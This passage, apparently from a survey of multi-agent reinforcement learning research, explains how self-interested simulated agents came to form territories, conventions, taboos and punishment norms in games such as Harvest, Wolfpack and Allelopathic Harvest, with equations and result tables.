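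In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a set distance earns a reward, which is larger if both are within that distance. The larger reward reflects the idea that two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers better than one. Agents hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or the qualifying distance was greater. Some learned to meet first and then hunt as a pair, while others learned to find the prey and wait for their partner. Depending on the settings, the estimated payoffs matched chicken, the stag hunt or the prisoner's dilemma.

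The two games differ in which policy is harder to carry out. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring its rival, but it has to aim to shoot. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is simple, while hunting together requires each wolf to track the other. When Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger neural networks, aggression rose in Gathering but lone hunting fell in Wolfpack. The greater capacity to learn therefore helped agents learn whichever profitable policy was harder to carry out, whether or not it was cooperative. This counts against the idea that agents will behave better as they become more capable, though the networks were tiny, with two layers of 32 units by default.

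Patient agents, meaning those that gave more weight to future rewards, defected more in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because an agent that spends time aiming at a rival now can eat undisturbed later. When apples were abundant enough, even patient agents left each other alone.

### Conflict that saved a shared resource

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) studied a resource that agents can destroy. Their commons game closely resembles Harvest. At each step, an apple grows in an empty spot with probability 0.01 if one or two apples are nearby, 0.05 if three or four are, and 0.1 if more are. If there are none nearby, no apple grows, as in Harvest. Agents can also fire a beam that removes an agent for 25 steps with one hit, and the agent that fires loses only the time it could have spent eating.

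An agent living alone learned to harvest sustainably, since it would bear the whole cost of taking too much. For groups, Perolat and colleagues found that individual rewards were a poor guide to what was happening, so they introduced four measures:

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i} R^i}{T}\right] \qquad E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |R^i - R^j|}{2N\sum_{i} R^i}$$

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} t^i\right] \qquad P = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[NT - \sum_{i}\sum_{t} I(o^i_t)\right]}{T}$$

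There are $N$ agents and $T$ steps in an episode, and $R^i$ is agent $i$'s total reward. Efficiency, $U$, is the group's reward per step. Equality, $E$, is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 1 when all agents earn the same and 1/12 when one agent out of twelve takes everything. Sustainability, $S$, averages $t^i$, the typical time at which agent $i$ collects its rewards. In an episode of 1,000 steps, $S$ is about 500 if the group collects rewards steadily throughout, and about 100 if it collects them steadily but finishes everything in the first 200 steps. The indicator $I$ is 1 when an agent is in a time-out, so peace, $P$, is the average number of agents in play.

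Groups went through three phases. In the first, which the researchers call naivety and which lasted roughly 900 episodes, agents moved almost at random, then gradually learned to head for dense patches. Apples remained plentiful, and the agents stopped tagging because it brought no benefit. In the second phase, tragedy, they harvested so efficiently that the apples had no time to grow back. At the worst point, they exhausted the supply about halfway through each episode and collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting randomly.

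The third phase, maturity, began after about 1,500 episodes. Agents learned that when apples were very scarce, tagging a rival left more for the tagger. Over time, they learned to tag even when apples were more plentiful. Peace declined steadily, but efficiency and sustainability recovered and eventually rose slightly above their original levels. The time-outs preserved the apples by reducing the number of agents that could eat at once. When Perolat and colleagues disabled tagging, groups often exhausted their apples before the end of the episode.

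The measure of peace shows that efficiency and sustainability recovered because of violence between agents. The agents were competing for food rather than punishing overharvesting, and none had to learn to hold back for the sake of the group. Without the measure of peace, the recovery could be mistaken for evidence that the agents had learned a norm of conservation.

Tagging also created something like property. In one experiment, the only agent out of twelve that could tag learned to keep the others out of a small territory, where it maintained a healthy stock of apples and earned more than they did. The other eleven generally depleted the rest of the map. The researchers note that fishing communities and participants in laboratory experiments have also divided shared resources into territories. But the other agents stayed out because the owner removed them whenever they came in, whereas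 Hume's rule of property works because people leave one another's goods alone, expecting others to do the same.

Perolat and colleagues let all twelve agents tag one another on three kinds of map: walled regions with one entrance, walled regions with several entrances, and an open map. Inequality was greatest where a single entrance made a region easy to guard. The first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the apples for a long time. Its advantage eventually faded when the regions were equally productive, but lasted when one region was richer than the rest. All the agents had the same abilities and learning rule, so luck in learning early was enough to create the inequality.

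Finally, the researchers compared the rewards of tagging and non-tagging policies for every possible mix of the two. Late in training, tagging gave an agent more reward in every mix, so the only equilibrium was for all twelve to tag. Average reward would have been highest with five taggers and seven non-taggers. Self-interested learning therefore got the group out of the tragedy but did not lead to the best available outcome. Perolat and colleagues conclude that trial and error may sometimes be enough to sustain a commons, without the bargaining and appeals to officials that people use. This conclusion concerns whether the apples last and leaves open whether the agents treat one another fairly.

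### A convention about berries

In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) built a game in which all agents gain from agreeing on a convention but prefer different ones. In this game, Allelopathic Harvest, 24 agents share a field of 685 berry plants in five colours. An agent earns a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. It can eat only ripe berries, but can use a planting beam to change an unripe berry to any colour. It can also "zap" another agent with a second beam, which removes that agent for 200 steps of an 8,000-step episode.

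The more berries there are of one colour, the faster that colour ripens. The growth rule combines two terms, one proportional to the number of berries and one that rises with its cube. If the field changes from five equal colours to one, the first term becomes 5 times as large and the second 125 times as large. Everyone would therefore eat far more in a field of a single colour, but planting takes time that an agent could spend eating, and each group would do best with its own colour.

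Köster and colleagues separated these difficulties by changing the berries at the start of each episode and the agents' tastes:

| Starting field | Agents' favourites | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One colour | The same for all | The most berries eaten |
| One colour | Four equal groups | Equally many berries eaten, but rewards differ between groups |
| Five equal colours | The same for all | One colour spreads, but planting stalls |
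| Five equal colours | Four equal groups | Groups compete over colours and eat the fewest berries |

Agents that preferred other colours learned to leave an already yellow field yellow, and they did almost no planting or zapping. The same agents did badly when they had to create a common colour themselves.

Even when all 24 agents shared a favourite colour, free riding caused planting to stall once that colour covered about 58% of the field. Every agent would benefit from more of the common colour, but beyond that point each did better by eating and leaving the planting to others. When groups had different favourites, they also faced the start-up problem, because planting one colour is largely wasted if the others plant something else. Populations overcame this problem only when a large enough proportion of agents shared a favourite, and not always then.

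In longer training runs, four groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4 agents each favoured a different colour, and no group favoured the fifth. The largest group favoured red. At first each group planted its own colour, and green and yellow survived for some time as secondary colours. Then the blue group began planting red, and later the yellow group did too. Agents planted less overall as they overwrote one another's work less. Köster and colleagues obtained similar results from other random starts.

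The measure of how far a population follows a convention compares the colours in the field with those expected if every agent planted only its favourite. For these groups, the expected mix is about 46% red, 21% of the next colour and 17% each of the other two. Much more red than that indicates that some agents are planting red even though they prefer another colour.

### How habit produces the convention

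These agents choose actions based on how well those actions have turned out in the past, without discussing what to do. Köster and colleagues call this learning model-free because the agents do not use a model of the world to plan ahead. Neuroscientists associate this kind of learning with habit. Köster and colleagues open their paper with Hume's two rowers, who keep time without having promised each other to do so, and suggest that some human conventions arise in the same way.

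A blue agent plants blue at first because blue berries are worth 2 to it. But eleven agents are planting red, so red becomes the most common colour, and because berries ripen faster when there are more of their colour, most of the ripe berries are soon red. The blue agent's own berries ripen slowly, and other agents recolour some of them. Once it can eat more than two red berries in the time it takes to find one blue one, it earns more from red. Planting red then becomes more rewarding than planting blue, and the agent's policy shifts towards red. Its planting makes red even more common, which reduces the value of every other colour for the remaining agents. No agent needs to know what the others prefer or expect at any stage.

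Once a colour dominates completely, an agent has little reason to depart from it. Köster and colleagues prove that a field of one colour is an equilibrium if

$$t < \frac{F(1) - F(1-\delta)}{F(\delta)}$$

where $t$ is the value of an agent's favourite berry compared with the dominant one, $F(x)$ is the ripening rate of a colour that fills a share $x$ of the field, and $\delta$ is the share that one agent could recolour. The top of the fraction is the growth that the agent would destroy, and the bottom is the growth that it would gain. Suppose ripening rose exactly with the cube of the share. An agent that could recolour 5% of the field would then leave it alone unless its favourite was worth more than 1,000 times as much as the dominant berry. In most of the experiments it was worth only twice as much. The proof does not cover the partly planted fields that agents usually reached.

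The red group gains most, earning 2 for each red berry while everyone else earns 1. The smaller groups still do better than they would in a deadlock, and no other single colour would help one group without making another worse off. The convention is therefore efficient but one-sided. Which colour wins also has little to do with any group's claim to it. When Köster and colleagues made four groups equal in size, the colour they had made brightest on the screen spread. When they made a minority's favourite berries valuable enough, the minority could shift the field towards its own colour.

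This resembles Hume's view that people rely on slight analogies to choose between rules that would work equally well. A common colour is an advantage in every run, but which colour it is depends on numbers, intensity of taste or brightness. The advantage comes directly from the growth rule, so it is evidence about this simulated field rather than about agents in general.

Habits also adapt slowly. In another experiment, the researchers trained 12 networks and drew 24 players from them at random, with repeats, for each episode, so the number of agents that favoured red varied widely between episodes. The agents could have recognised this and settled on a different colour each time, but they did not learn to. They had acquired a convention without the ability to reconsider it when circumstances changed. Natural law theorists would count this against any claim that the agents had grasped a reason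 for the convention.

### Learners that anticipate their partners

All of these agents treat others as part of the environment. If an agent could learn that its behaviour affects how others behave later, it might cooperate for selfish reasons. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculated when ordinary self-interested learners have a selfish reason to cooperate. In their donation game, an agent that cooperates loses $c$ and gives its partner a larger benefit $b$. The same two agents meet repeatedly, and each can see what both did in the previous round.

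One stable cooperative policy is win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both agents did the same thing last time and defects otherwise. If both follow it, each earns $b-c$ per round. An agent that defects once earns $b$ immediately and 0 in the next round, when both defect, after which cooperation resumes. Over these two rounds, cooperating is better if

$$(b-c) + \gamma(b-c) > b, \quad\text{or}\quad \gamma > \frac{c}{b-c}.$$

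With $b=3$ and $c=1$, the discount factor must exceed 0.5. Tit-for-tat is not stable among these learners. A patient agent facing it does best by always cooperating, and an impatient agent does best by always defecting, so neither has a reason to keep retaliating.

Agents can sustain cooperation without observing their partner if defection changes the world they share. Geng and colleagues considered a world that any defection degrades and mutual cooperation restores. Cooperation brings the benefit $b_A$ in the good state and $b_B$ in the degraded one, and agents can sustain it in both states if $\gamma > c/(b_A - b_B)$. Patience promotes cooperation in these models because the harm from defecting comes later, but it promoted aggression in Gathering because the reward from tagging came later. A patient agent favours whichever policy earns the most reward in the long run, and the designers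 determine which policy that is.

Geng and colleagues also find that in a single-round dilemma, agents that start with high estimates of cooperation's value and explore too little can keep cooperating most of the time, even though defection would always bring a higher reward. The pattern disappears when the agents try enough random actions. Cooperation in a simulation may therefore be an error that the agents have not yet corrected.

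Other researchers give agents more information about how their partners learn. An early method, LOLA, lets an agent calculate how its actions will alter its opponent's next learning step. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) recounts that agents trained this way learned tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players play many rounds. But LOLA needs information that an agent would not normally have, such as its opponent's learning rule.

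*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) removed that requirement. Its learning-aware agents remember a long series of games, so they can see a partner's behaviour change. The partner may be a naive learner, which adjusts its policy after each batch of games but does not account for anyone else's learning. The training method credits each of a learning-aware agent's actions with all the rewards that follow from it, including those the agent earns after the partner has adapted.

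Learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners. They made cooperation the naive learner's best option while keeping a larger share of the gains for themselves. When two extortionists then trained against each other, each pressured the other into cooperating. A mixed population of naive and learning-aware agents also reached cooperation, even when every agent started by defecting. A population of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, because without naive partners they had no opportunity to see that their own behaviour could change another agent's.

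The same method worked in a two-player version of Cleanup. Learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more evenly, attacked each other less and earned more than agents trained by other methods. With naive partners, they did less of the cleaning. Despite this extortion, the naive partners earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained cooperation with more ordinary training. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a simple opponent with randomly chosen habits. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they were facing, so they learned to work it out during each 100-round game and adjust. Their readiness to adjust made them open to extortion, and the pressure they put on each other led to cooperation. When the researchers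 identified the opponents in advance or removed the simple ones, the learners defected against each other. With one of the two training algorithms, some runs between extortionists returned to defection after a period of cooperation.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a related theory of idealised agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such agents can reason about others that run similar algorithms, which lets them cooperate in ways unavailable to agents that treat themselves as separate from the world.

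In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further and had a computer search for the learning rule itself. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the resulting agent got a naive learner to cooperate in 92.9% of rounds while itself cooperating in only 16.4%. When the researchers replayed the games with the agent fixed at its final policy from the first match onwards, the naive learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. Its cooperation therefore depended on how the agent's behaviour changed over time, not just on the agent's final policy. Two copies of the agent cooperated with each other in 99.8% of their final rounds.

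That last result is weaker evidence than it seems that self-interest can produce cooperation. Cooperation appeared only when the rule trained against copies of itself, and in those cases Lee and colleagues credited both agents with their average payoff. Agents that both cooperated earned 3 each, while a lone defector earned 5 and its partner 0, an average of 2.5. Sharing credit therefore made exploiting a copy worse than cooperating with it, which removed the temptation to defect that defines the dilemma.

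Meulemans, Weis and their colleagues did not share credit in this way, and showed that agents can learn to cooperate in some dilemmas without any added reward for others' welfare. Instead, the agents must meet the same partner for long enough to influence it, and the designers must supply a suitable mix of partners during training. The experiments involve only two players, and in a large group one agent has much less influence over what each of the others learns. Lee and colleagues leave Harvest and Cleanup to future work.

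This cooperation also depends on the partner's ability to reciprocate. A learning-aware agent cooperates with an equal but exploits a naive learner, even though the naive learner's claim to fair treatment is no weaker. Hume might still recognise this as justice among rough equals, but Aquinas and Turiel would not.

### What the experimenters chose

Order can arise without any moral reward. Self-interested learners formed territories, agreed on a colour and sustained mutual cooperation. In each case, the agents that did best had an advantage, such as a guarded entrance, a larger group or a better grasp of how their partner learned. No agent's reward reflected another's loss, so none had an incentive to correct the imbalance.

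The experimenters still decided how much agents could gain from each kind of order. Köster and colleagues write that they chose the growth numbers to "entice players to converge on one color". In *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a later collection of test environments, Allelopathic Harvest has two groups of eight agents, and ripening rises only in proportion to a colour's numbers. Vinitsky and colleagues also used two groups of eight in their version, which added public sanctions. Changing from three equal colours to one makes ripening 3 times as fast under a proportional rule and 27 times as fast under a cubic one, so designers can adjust the pressure to conform by changing the rule.

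The actions researchers give agents matter just as much. In the human experiments on which Perolat and colleagues modelled their game, participants could pay to fine one another. The researchers replaced fines with time-outs, which they considered more realistic because a time-out has an effect within the game. Time-outs allowed conflict to preserve the apples by reducing the number of agents eating them, which fines would not have done. In Allelopathic Harvest, by contrast, populations established a common colour more thoroughly when Köster and colleagues disabled agents' ability to remove others by zapping them. No agent in either game could make a promise, propose a division or object to one.

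The designers also usually gave every agent the same powers. Köster and colleagues call this assumption equipotency, meaning that each agent is equally able to bring about what it favours. Their measure of convention depends on it, because otherwise a field full of red might only show that the agents that favoured red could plant faster. Real societies rarely meet this condition. When Perolat and colleagues armed only one of twelve agents, that agent took a territory for itself and the others had no means of taking it back.

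## Experiments in which agents punish rule-breakers

Agents in Gathering and the commons game hit one another with beams mainly to get at food. In other experiments, designers reward agents either for hitting an offender or for punishing whatever the rest of the group punishes. These agents come closer to having social norms, because sanctions uphold their shared behaviour. But sanctions can uphold useless or harmful norms as well as useful ones.

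### Silly rules

People enforce many rules that have no obvious use. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls these "silly rules". It defines a rule as important if one agent's compliance directly brings another agent a material benefit. Speed limits are important because obeying them makes accidents less likely. A rule is silly if compliance brings nobody else such a benefit, as with a dress code. People who follow a silly rule may still care about it deeply.

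Their main example comes from ethnographers who observed the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine of them. They shot most of their game with a shotgun. One man makes much longer arrows and decorates them with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village.

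Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that such rules help people find out whether their group enforces its rules at all. In their simulation, groups of 100 agents meet in pairs, and an outsider either keeps or breaks a rule. One agent in the pair is the potential victim and the other is a bystander. Some agents are punishers and some are not, and the outsider keeps the rule only if the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider keeps it and loses 1 when the outsider breaks it. When a share $\theta$ of the group are punishers, the victim's average payoff is

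$$\theta - (1-\theta) = 2\theta - 1,$$

so membership is worthwhile only if more than half the group are punishers. If the rule is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing but still sees whether the bystander was a punisher. Silly rules therefore provide information without risk, although punishers pay a small cost in every meeting to signal that they would punish. Any agent can leave the group for good.

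Agents estimate $\theta$ as the fraction of agents they have seen who were punishers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave some agents a confident starting belief, as if they had already seen 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers. Others started with a shaken belief, with counts of 1.2 and 0.8. Both starting estimates are 0.6, but a single meeting with a non-punisher lowers the confident estimate only to 0.59 and the shaken one to 0.4. A few chance meetings with non-punishers can therefore lead shaken agents to leave a group that is worth staying in.

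When agents were confident, silly rules only lowered their payoffs, and groups with many of them shrank and collapsed more often. Silly rules helped when agents' confidence was shaken and signalling reduced their payoffs only slightly. About 75% of groups with nine meetings under silly rules for every meeting under an important rule lasted 250 time steps, with about 50 members on average, while groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. Silly rules also helped when only 40% of agents were punishers, because members discovered sooner that they should leave.

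These agents begin with full knowledge of the rules, and punishers don't have to learn how to punish. The simulation explains why a group might benefit from silly rules it already has.

### A poisonous berry and a harmless one

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (*PNAS*, 2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had agents learn from scratch to enforce and obey rules. Their game is unrelated to Allelopathic Harvest, though both involve berries. Eight agents, drawn from a population of 12, look for berries in a field for 1,000 steps. There are 24 kinds of berry, each a different colour, and a berry brings a reward of 4. Berries are so plentiful that agents do not compete for them.

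Pink berries are poisonous. One hundred steps after an agent eats one, its reward for each berry falls to 1. As in Harvest, the delay makes it hard for the agent to learn which act caused the drop.

Agents can fire a punishing beam at one another. Köster and colleagues trained separate populations under three conditions:

1. **No rule.** No berry is taboo.
2. **A useful taboo.** An agent that eats a pink berry becomes marked, which means that it changes colour in the eyes of the other agents. It cannot see its own mark.
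3. **A useful taboo and a pointless one.** An agent also becomes marked if it eats a berry of one particular harmless kind.

An agent that fires the beam at another agent loses 20 points of reward, and the target loses 35. If the target is marked, the punisher also receives the 35 points that the target loses, and the mark disappears.

| Target | Effect on punisher | Effect on target | Effect on group |
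|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

Even a justified punishment therefore reduces the group's total reward by 20, the value of five berries. A poisoned agent loses 3 on each berry it eats, so a punishment makes up for this loss if it later prevents agents from eating about seven berries while poisoned. Punishing an agent for eating the harmless berry prevents no poisoning, so it doesn't directly recover any of the loss.

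An agent gains a reward of 4 from eating a taboo berry and loses 35 if it is punished. Ignoring the poison, eating one is worthwhile only if the chance of punishment is below 4/35, or about 11%. Agents therefore have little reason to obey a taboo until others enforce it fairly reliably.

### Enforcement before compliance

Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations with the useful taboo alone and 15 with both taboos. Populations without a rule never learned to avoid the poison. In both taboo conditions, the time agents spent poisoned soon fell, because punishment followed the mistake much sooner than the poison's effects did. After the initial learning, these populations also earned more reward than those without a rule, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment.

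For part of training, groups with the pointless taboo earned the most. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared the total rewards of the two taboo conditions in each. The pointless taboo brought a significant benefit in three periods in the middle:

| Period | Test statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | t(28) = 3.94 | 0.0005 |
| Fifth | t(28) = 3.26 | 0.003 |
| Sixth | t(28) = 2.43 | 0.022 |

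The results for the fourth and fifth periods remain significant after a correction for making ten comparisons. The sixth does not.

The order in which agents learned helps explain this benefit. They first stopped hitting unmarked agents, which had only reduced their reward. They then hit marked agents more often as they got better at spotting, chasing and aiming at them. They began eating fewer taboo berries only after that, and punishments became rarer because there were fewer offenders. Agents with two taboos broke more rules at the start, so they had more chances to practise punishing. Later they ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one taboo, although the field contained twice as many.

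Köster and colleagues' explanation is that an agent can chase and hit a marked neighbour in the same way whatever the offence, so practice with one rule improves enforcement of another. Compliance does not transfer between rules, because an agent has to learn separately which berries to avoid. In a post of the same title on DeepMind's website, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) emphasise that both enforcement and compliance "need training to develop". A payoff matrix would leave out the benefit of practice, because a player in a matrix can punish without learning how.

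If the explanation is right, populations that punish more early in training should later spend less time poisoned. Köster and colleagues compared punishment in the first fifth of training with poisoning in the second fifth. With the useful taboo alone, the correlation was strong (r = −0.79, p = 0.0004). With both taboos, it was weaker and not statistically significant (r = −0.39, p = 0.15). The support is therefore weaker in the condition the explanation is meant to cover, possibly because nearly all the populations with two taboos punished often and later avoided the poison, which left little variation to correlate.

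The researchers also tested what individual agents had learned. They copied agents at 20 points in training, switched off learning and placed each copy in an empty room with one berry or one marked agent. They measured how many steps, up to 30, the copy took to eat the berry or fire at the marked agent. Only agents trained with a taboo learned to avoid the pink berry. Agents trained with both taboos also avoided the harmless taboo berry. They avoided the pink berry more strongly and punished the marked agent sooner than agents trained with only the useful taboo.

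The agents avoided taboo berries even when nobody was there to punish them. But learning was switched off during this test, so it doesn't show whether they would keep avoiding the berries if they continued learning without punishment.

### What the berry experiment leaves out

Köster and colleagues chose which berries were taboo, had the environment mark offenders, and rewarded agents for punishing them. The agents learned how to enforce and obey the norm, but they did not choose its content. Köster and colleagues write that they "have not modeled the emergence of the rules themselves". They compare their setup to medieval Iceland, where an official called the law speaker could declare an act unlawful but ordinary citizens had to enforce the judgment.

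They also warn that a benefit to the group would not by itself explain why human societies have silly rules. An evolutionary explanation would have to show that the benefit outweighs the advantage of individuals who do not follow or enforce them. The researchers also did not test two useful taboos together. A second poisonous berry with its own taboo would presumably provide just as much practice, and avoiding it would bring a benefit too. The experiment is therefore evidence that practice is valuable, and a pointless rule is one way to provide it.

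The useful taboo also differs from most moral rules. Eating a pink berry harms only the agent that eats it, so the taboo resembles health advice backed by punishment. It would not count as important under the 2018 definition, which requires a direct benefit to another agent. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) make the related criticism that the game contains no conflict between what is best for the individual and what is best for the group. The game therefore cannot show whether learned enforcement restrains agents that gain by harming others.

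### Learning what the group punishes

Vinitsky and colleagues let the content of the norm emerge from the agents' behaviour. Each agent has a classifier, a second neural network that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent currently sees. All agents can read a public record of sanctions. Whenever one agent has another within range of its beam, the record stores what the first agent saw and whether it fired the beam.

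The classifier $\Psi$ takes an agent's view $c$ and produces a probability that an agent with that view would fire. Training reduces the error

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{(c,z)}\left[-z\log \Psi(c) - (1-z)\log\left(1-\Psi(c)\right)\right],$$

where $M$ is the number of opportunities to punish, and $z$ is 1 if the agent fired and 0 if it did not. Suppose the classifier gives a probability of 0.9. If the agent did fire, this case adds about 0.11 to the sum. If it did not, the case adds about 2.30, and training lowers the classifier's prediction for similar views.

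The prediction then determines an added reward:

$$\Omega(o_t,a_t) = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if the agent fires and } \Psi(o_t) \ge 0.5,\\ -\beta & \text{if the agent fires and } \Psi(o_t) < 0.5,\\ 0 & \text{if the agent does not fire.}\end{cases}$$

Here $o_t$ is what the agent observes and $a_t$ is its action. In most experiments, $\beta$ was twice $\alpha$, so an agent lost more reward for a punishment that went against the group than it gained for one in line with the group. Agents learn to increase the discounted sum of this reward and their ordinary reward from the environment. The added reward gives agents a motive to punish as the group does. It contains no term for others' welfare and no direct reward for obeying the norm. Agents have a reason to obey only because the others may punish them if they don't.

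Vinitsky and colleagues tested these agents in two games. Their version of Allelopathic Harvest has red, green and blue berries, and eight agents prefer red, eight prefer green and none prefers blue. The second game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution. If agents clean both kinds equally, no apples grow, so they have to share the work and agree on which kind to clean. In both games, an agent takes on the colour of its latest planting or cleaning, and may turn grey when it eats, so the others can see who has been working and who may be free riding.

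The researchers ran Allelopathic Harvest 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times, and compared the results with those of agents that had no added reward. With the classifier, the most common berry covered more than half the field on average, and in the cleaning game agents concentrated on one kind of pollution. Total reward rose in both games. These totals include the losses from punishment but leave out the added reward for conforming.

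Agents fired the punishment beam about as often as before in Allelopathic Harvest and more often in the cleaning game, but they used it differently. In Allelopathic Harvest, the classifier increased the extra risk of punishment for agents that were free riding or planting the second most common colour. An agent could lower its risk by planting the dominant colour, which gave it a reason to work and to plant the same colour as the others.

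Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. Early in training, agents fire partly at random and partly to compete for berries. If they happen to hit grey agents slightly more often than others, the classifiers detect the pattern and agents earn the added reward for following it. Grey agents then suffer more hits, which strengthens the pattern in the public record, and a chance difference grows into a shared norm.

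### A norm that nobody preferred

If agents happen to plant many blue berries early on and punish free riders, their classifiers learn to treat planting blue as acceptable, and the population can also settle on a blue field. Blue came to dominate in several runs.

In a blue field, all agents earn a reward of 1 per berry. In a red field, half earn 2 and half earn 1, an average of 1.5. If every agent eats the same number of berries whichever colour fills the field, switching from blue to red would benefit eight agents without harming the other eight, and switching from blue to green would do the same for the other group. When self-interested agents settled on red in the 2020 study of this game, at least no other single colour would have helped one group without hurting the other.

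The agents had no way to agree on a change. A lone agent that began planting red would barely change the field and would stand out as a target for punishment. Blue fields did drift slightly late in training, possibly because no agent preferred them, but remained mostly blue. A blue field may still be better than the deadlock in which agents overwrite one another's planting, so a norm can improve on disorder and still be worse than the alternatives.

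The agents also learned to respond to the visible sign of work instead of the work itself. In an earlier design, agents in a nearly uniform field had little left to plant, so they turned grey when they ate and looked like free riders. They learned to avoid this by rapidly recolouring berries, which meant the norm rewarded looking busy. Vinitsky and colleagues removed this behaviour by changing the environment so that agents turned grey less often as one colour took over.

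To find out which parts of the design mattered, the researchers changed them one at a time in the cleaning game, with ten runs for each change. In the main experiments they froze the classifiers after a set number of steps, so that agents stopped updating their view of what the group punished. When the classifiers kept learning, total reward rose sharply at first and then fell. One possible reason is that a successful norm removes the offences a classifier learns from, so it loses the ability to recognise them. Another is that some agents still fire at cooperators by mistake, and the classifiers learn to recommend firing at them.

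In a second test, each classifier learned only from sanctions that its own agent had observed. Groups still earned more than those without classifiers, but less than groups with the public record, perhaps because each agent had fewer examples. In a third test, the researchers set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.9, slightly less than the value of an apple. An agent could then profit by punishing against the norm if doing so gained it an apple. Total reward fell slightly but stayed above that of groups without classifiers.

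Agents still find it difficult to learn an unfamiliar norm from sanctions. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed a newcomer in simulated communities that enforced 50 silly rules, such as an arbitrary way of queueing. Reinforcement learners trained separately on each rule for a million steps completed their task without breaking the rule in 8.0% or 12.7% of episodes, depending on the type of network. The best language model did so in 55.3%.

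### Victims and third parties as punishers

The agents in these experiments could punish offences that had not harmed them, which researchers call third-party punishment. In direct punishment, an agent punishes its own partner. Dasgupta and Musolesi compared the two in groups of five agents playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After each round, agents could punish their partner, a player in another pair, or both, depending on the experiment. In some experiments they could also choose partners using a public reputation score. Cooperating and punishing defectors raised an agent's score, while defecting and punishing cooperators lowered it.

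Punishment cost the punisher 10 and the target 3. Dasgupta and Musolesi called the punishment of a defector just and tried two payments for it:

| Payment for just punishment | Net effect on punisher | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −3 | Agents did not learn to punish, and cooperation failed |
| 12 | +2 | All kinds of population learned to cooperate |

With the lower reward for punishing, each agent did better by leaving punishment to others. This is second-order free riding, which means benefiting from the cooperation that punishment produces without giving up any reward to punish. A good reputation could attract better partners, but this was not enough to make agents punish. Like the agents in the berry experiment, they learned to enforce a norm only when they received more reward for enforcing it than they lost by doing so.

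With the higher reward for just punishment, third-party punishment led to more cooperation than direct punishment, and allowing both led to the most cooperation in the shortest time. But groups with only direct punishment eventually earned the highest total reward, and groups with both kinds earned the lowest. A just punishment reduces the combined reward of punisher and target by only 1, because the punisher gains 2 and the target loses 3, while punishing a cooperator reduces it by 13. Groups that allowed third-party punishment kept punishing some cooperators, and allowing both kinds created twice as many occasions for this mistake.

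Practice may explain the difference, as it did with the pointless taboo. Agents that could punish only their own partners at first punished many cooperators, which discouraged cooperation, and defection remained common until about the 350th episode. But meeting so many defectors gave them plenty of opportunities to learn which agents were worth punishing, and they eventually stopped punishing cooperators. Third-party punishers established cooperation so quickly that they may have met too few defectors to learn the distinction well. Agents can therefore cooperate at a high rate without treating one another justly, even by the designers' standard of justice.

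The designers also fixed that standard in advance. The environment rewarded agents for punishing defectors and kept an accurate record of every agent's reputation. Dasgupta and Musolesi describe this as a "top-down normative order" and suggest that future agents should develop their own norms.

### Dividing labour through sanctions

In *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022) studied whether sanctions could lead self-interested learners to do useful work that brings them no reward. In their settlement game, 100 agents on a grid repeatedly choose to be foragers, hunters, cleaners or soldiers. Hunting brings a higher reward than foraging but requires enough hunters nearby. Cleaners and soldiers get no reward for their work. Cleaners remove waste that lowers their neighbours' rewards, and soldiers protect neighbours from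 attacks that take everything they earned.

A norm in this model is a table that sets how much an agent in one role gives to, or takes from, a neighbour in another role. For example, a norm might require hunters to give resources to cleaners. Sanctions only move resources between agents, so they destroy nothing, unlike the beams in the other experiments. Every agent must apply the same table, and agents learn only which role to take.

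The norms come from a separate process of trial and error. A computer begins with a random table, changes some of its entries, lets a group learn under the new version and keeps it if it scores higher. The score of a norm $S$ is

$$F(S) = R - \lambda \lVert S\rVert_0,$$

where $R$ is the average reward in the group, $\lVert S\rVert_0$ is the number of rules in the table, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each rule. Yaman and colleagues see this as a model of cultural group selection, in which groups with more successful norms prevail.

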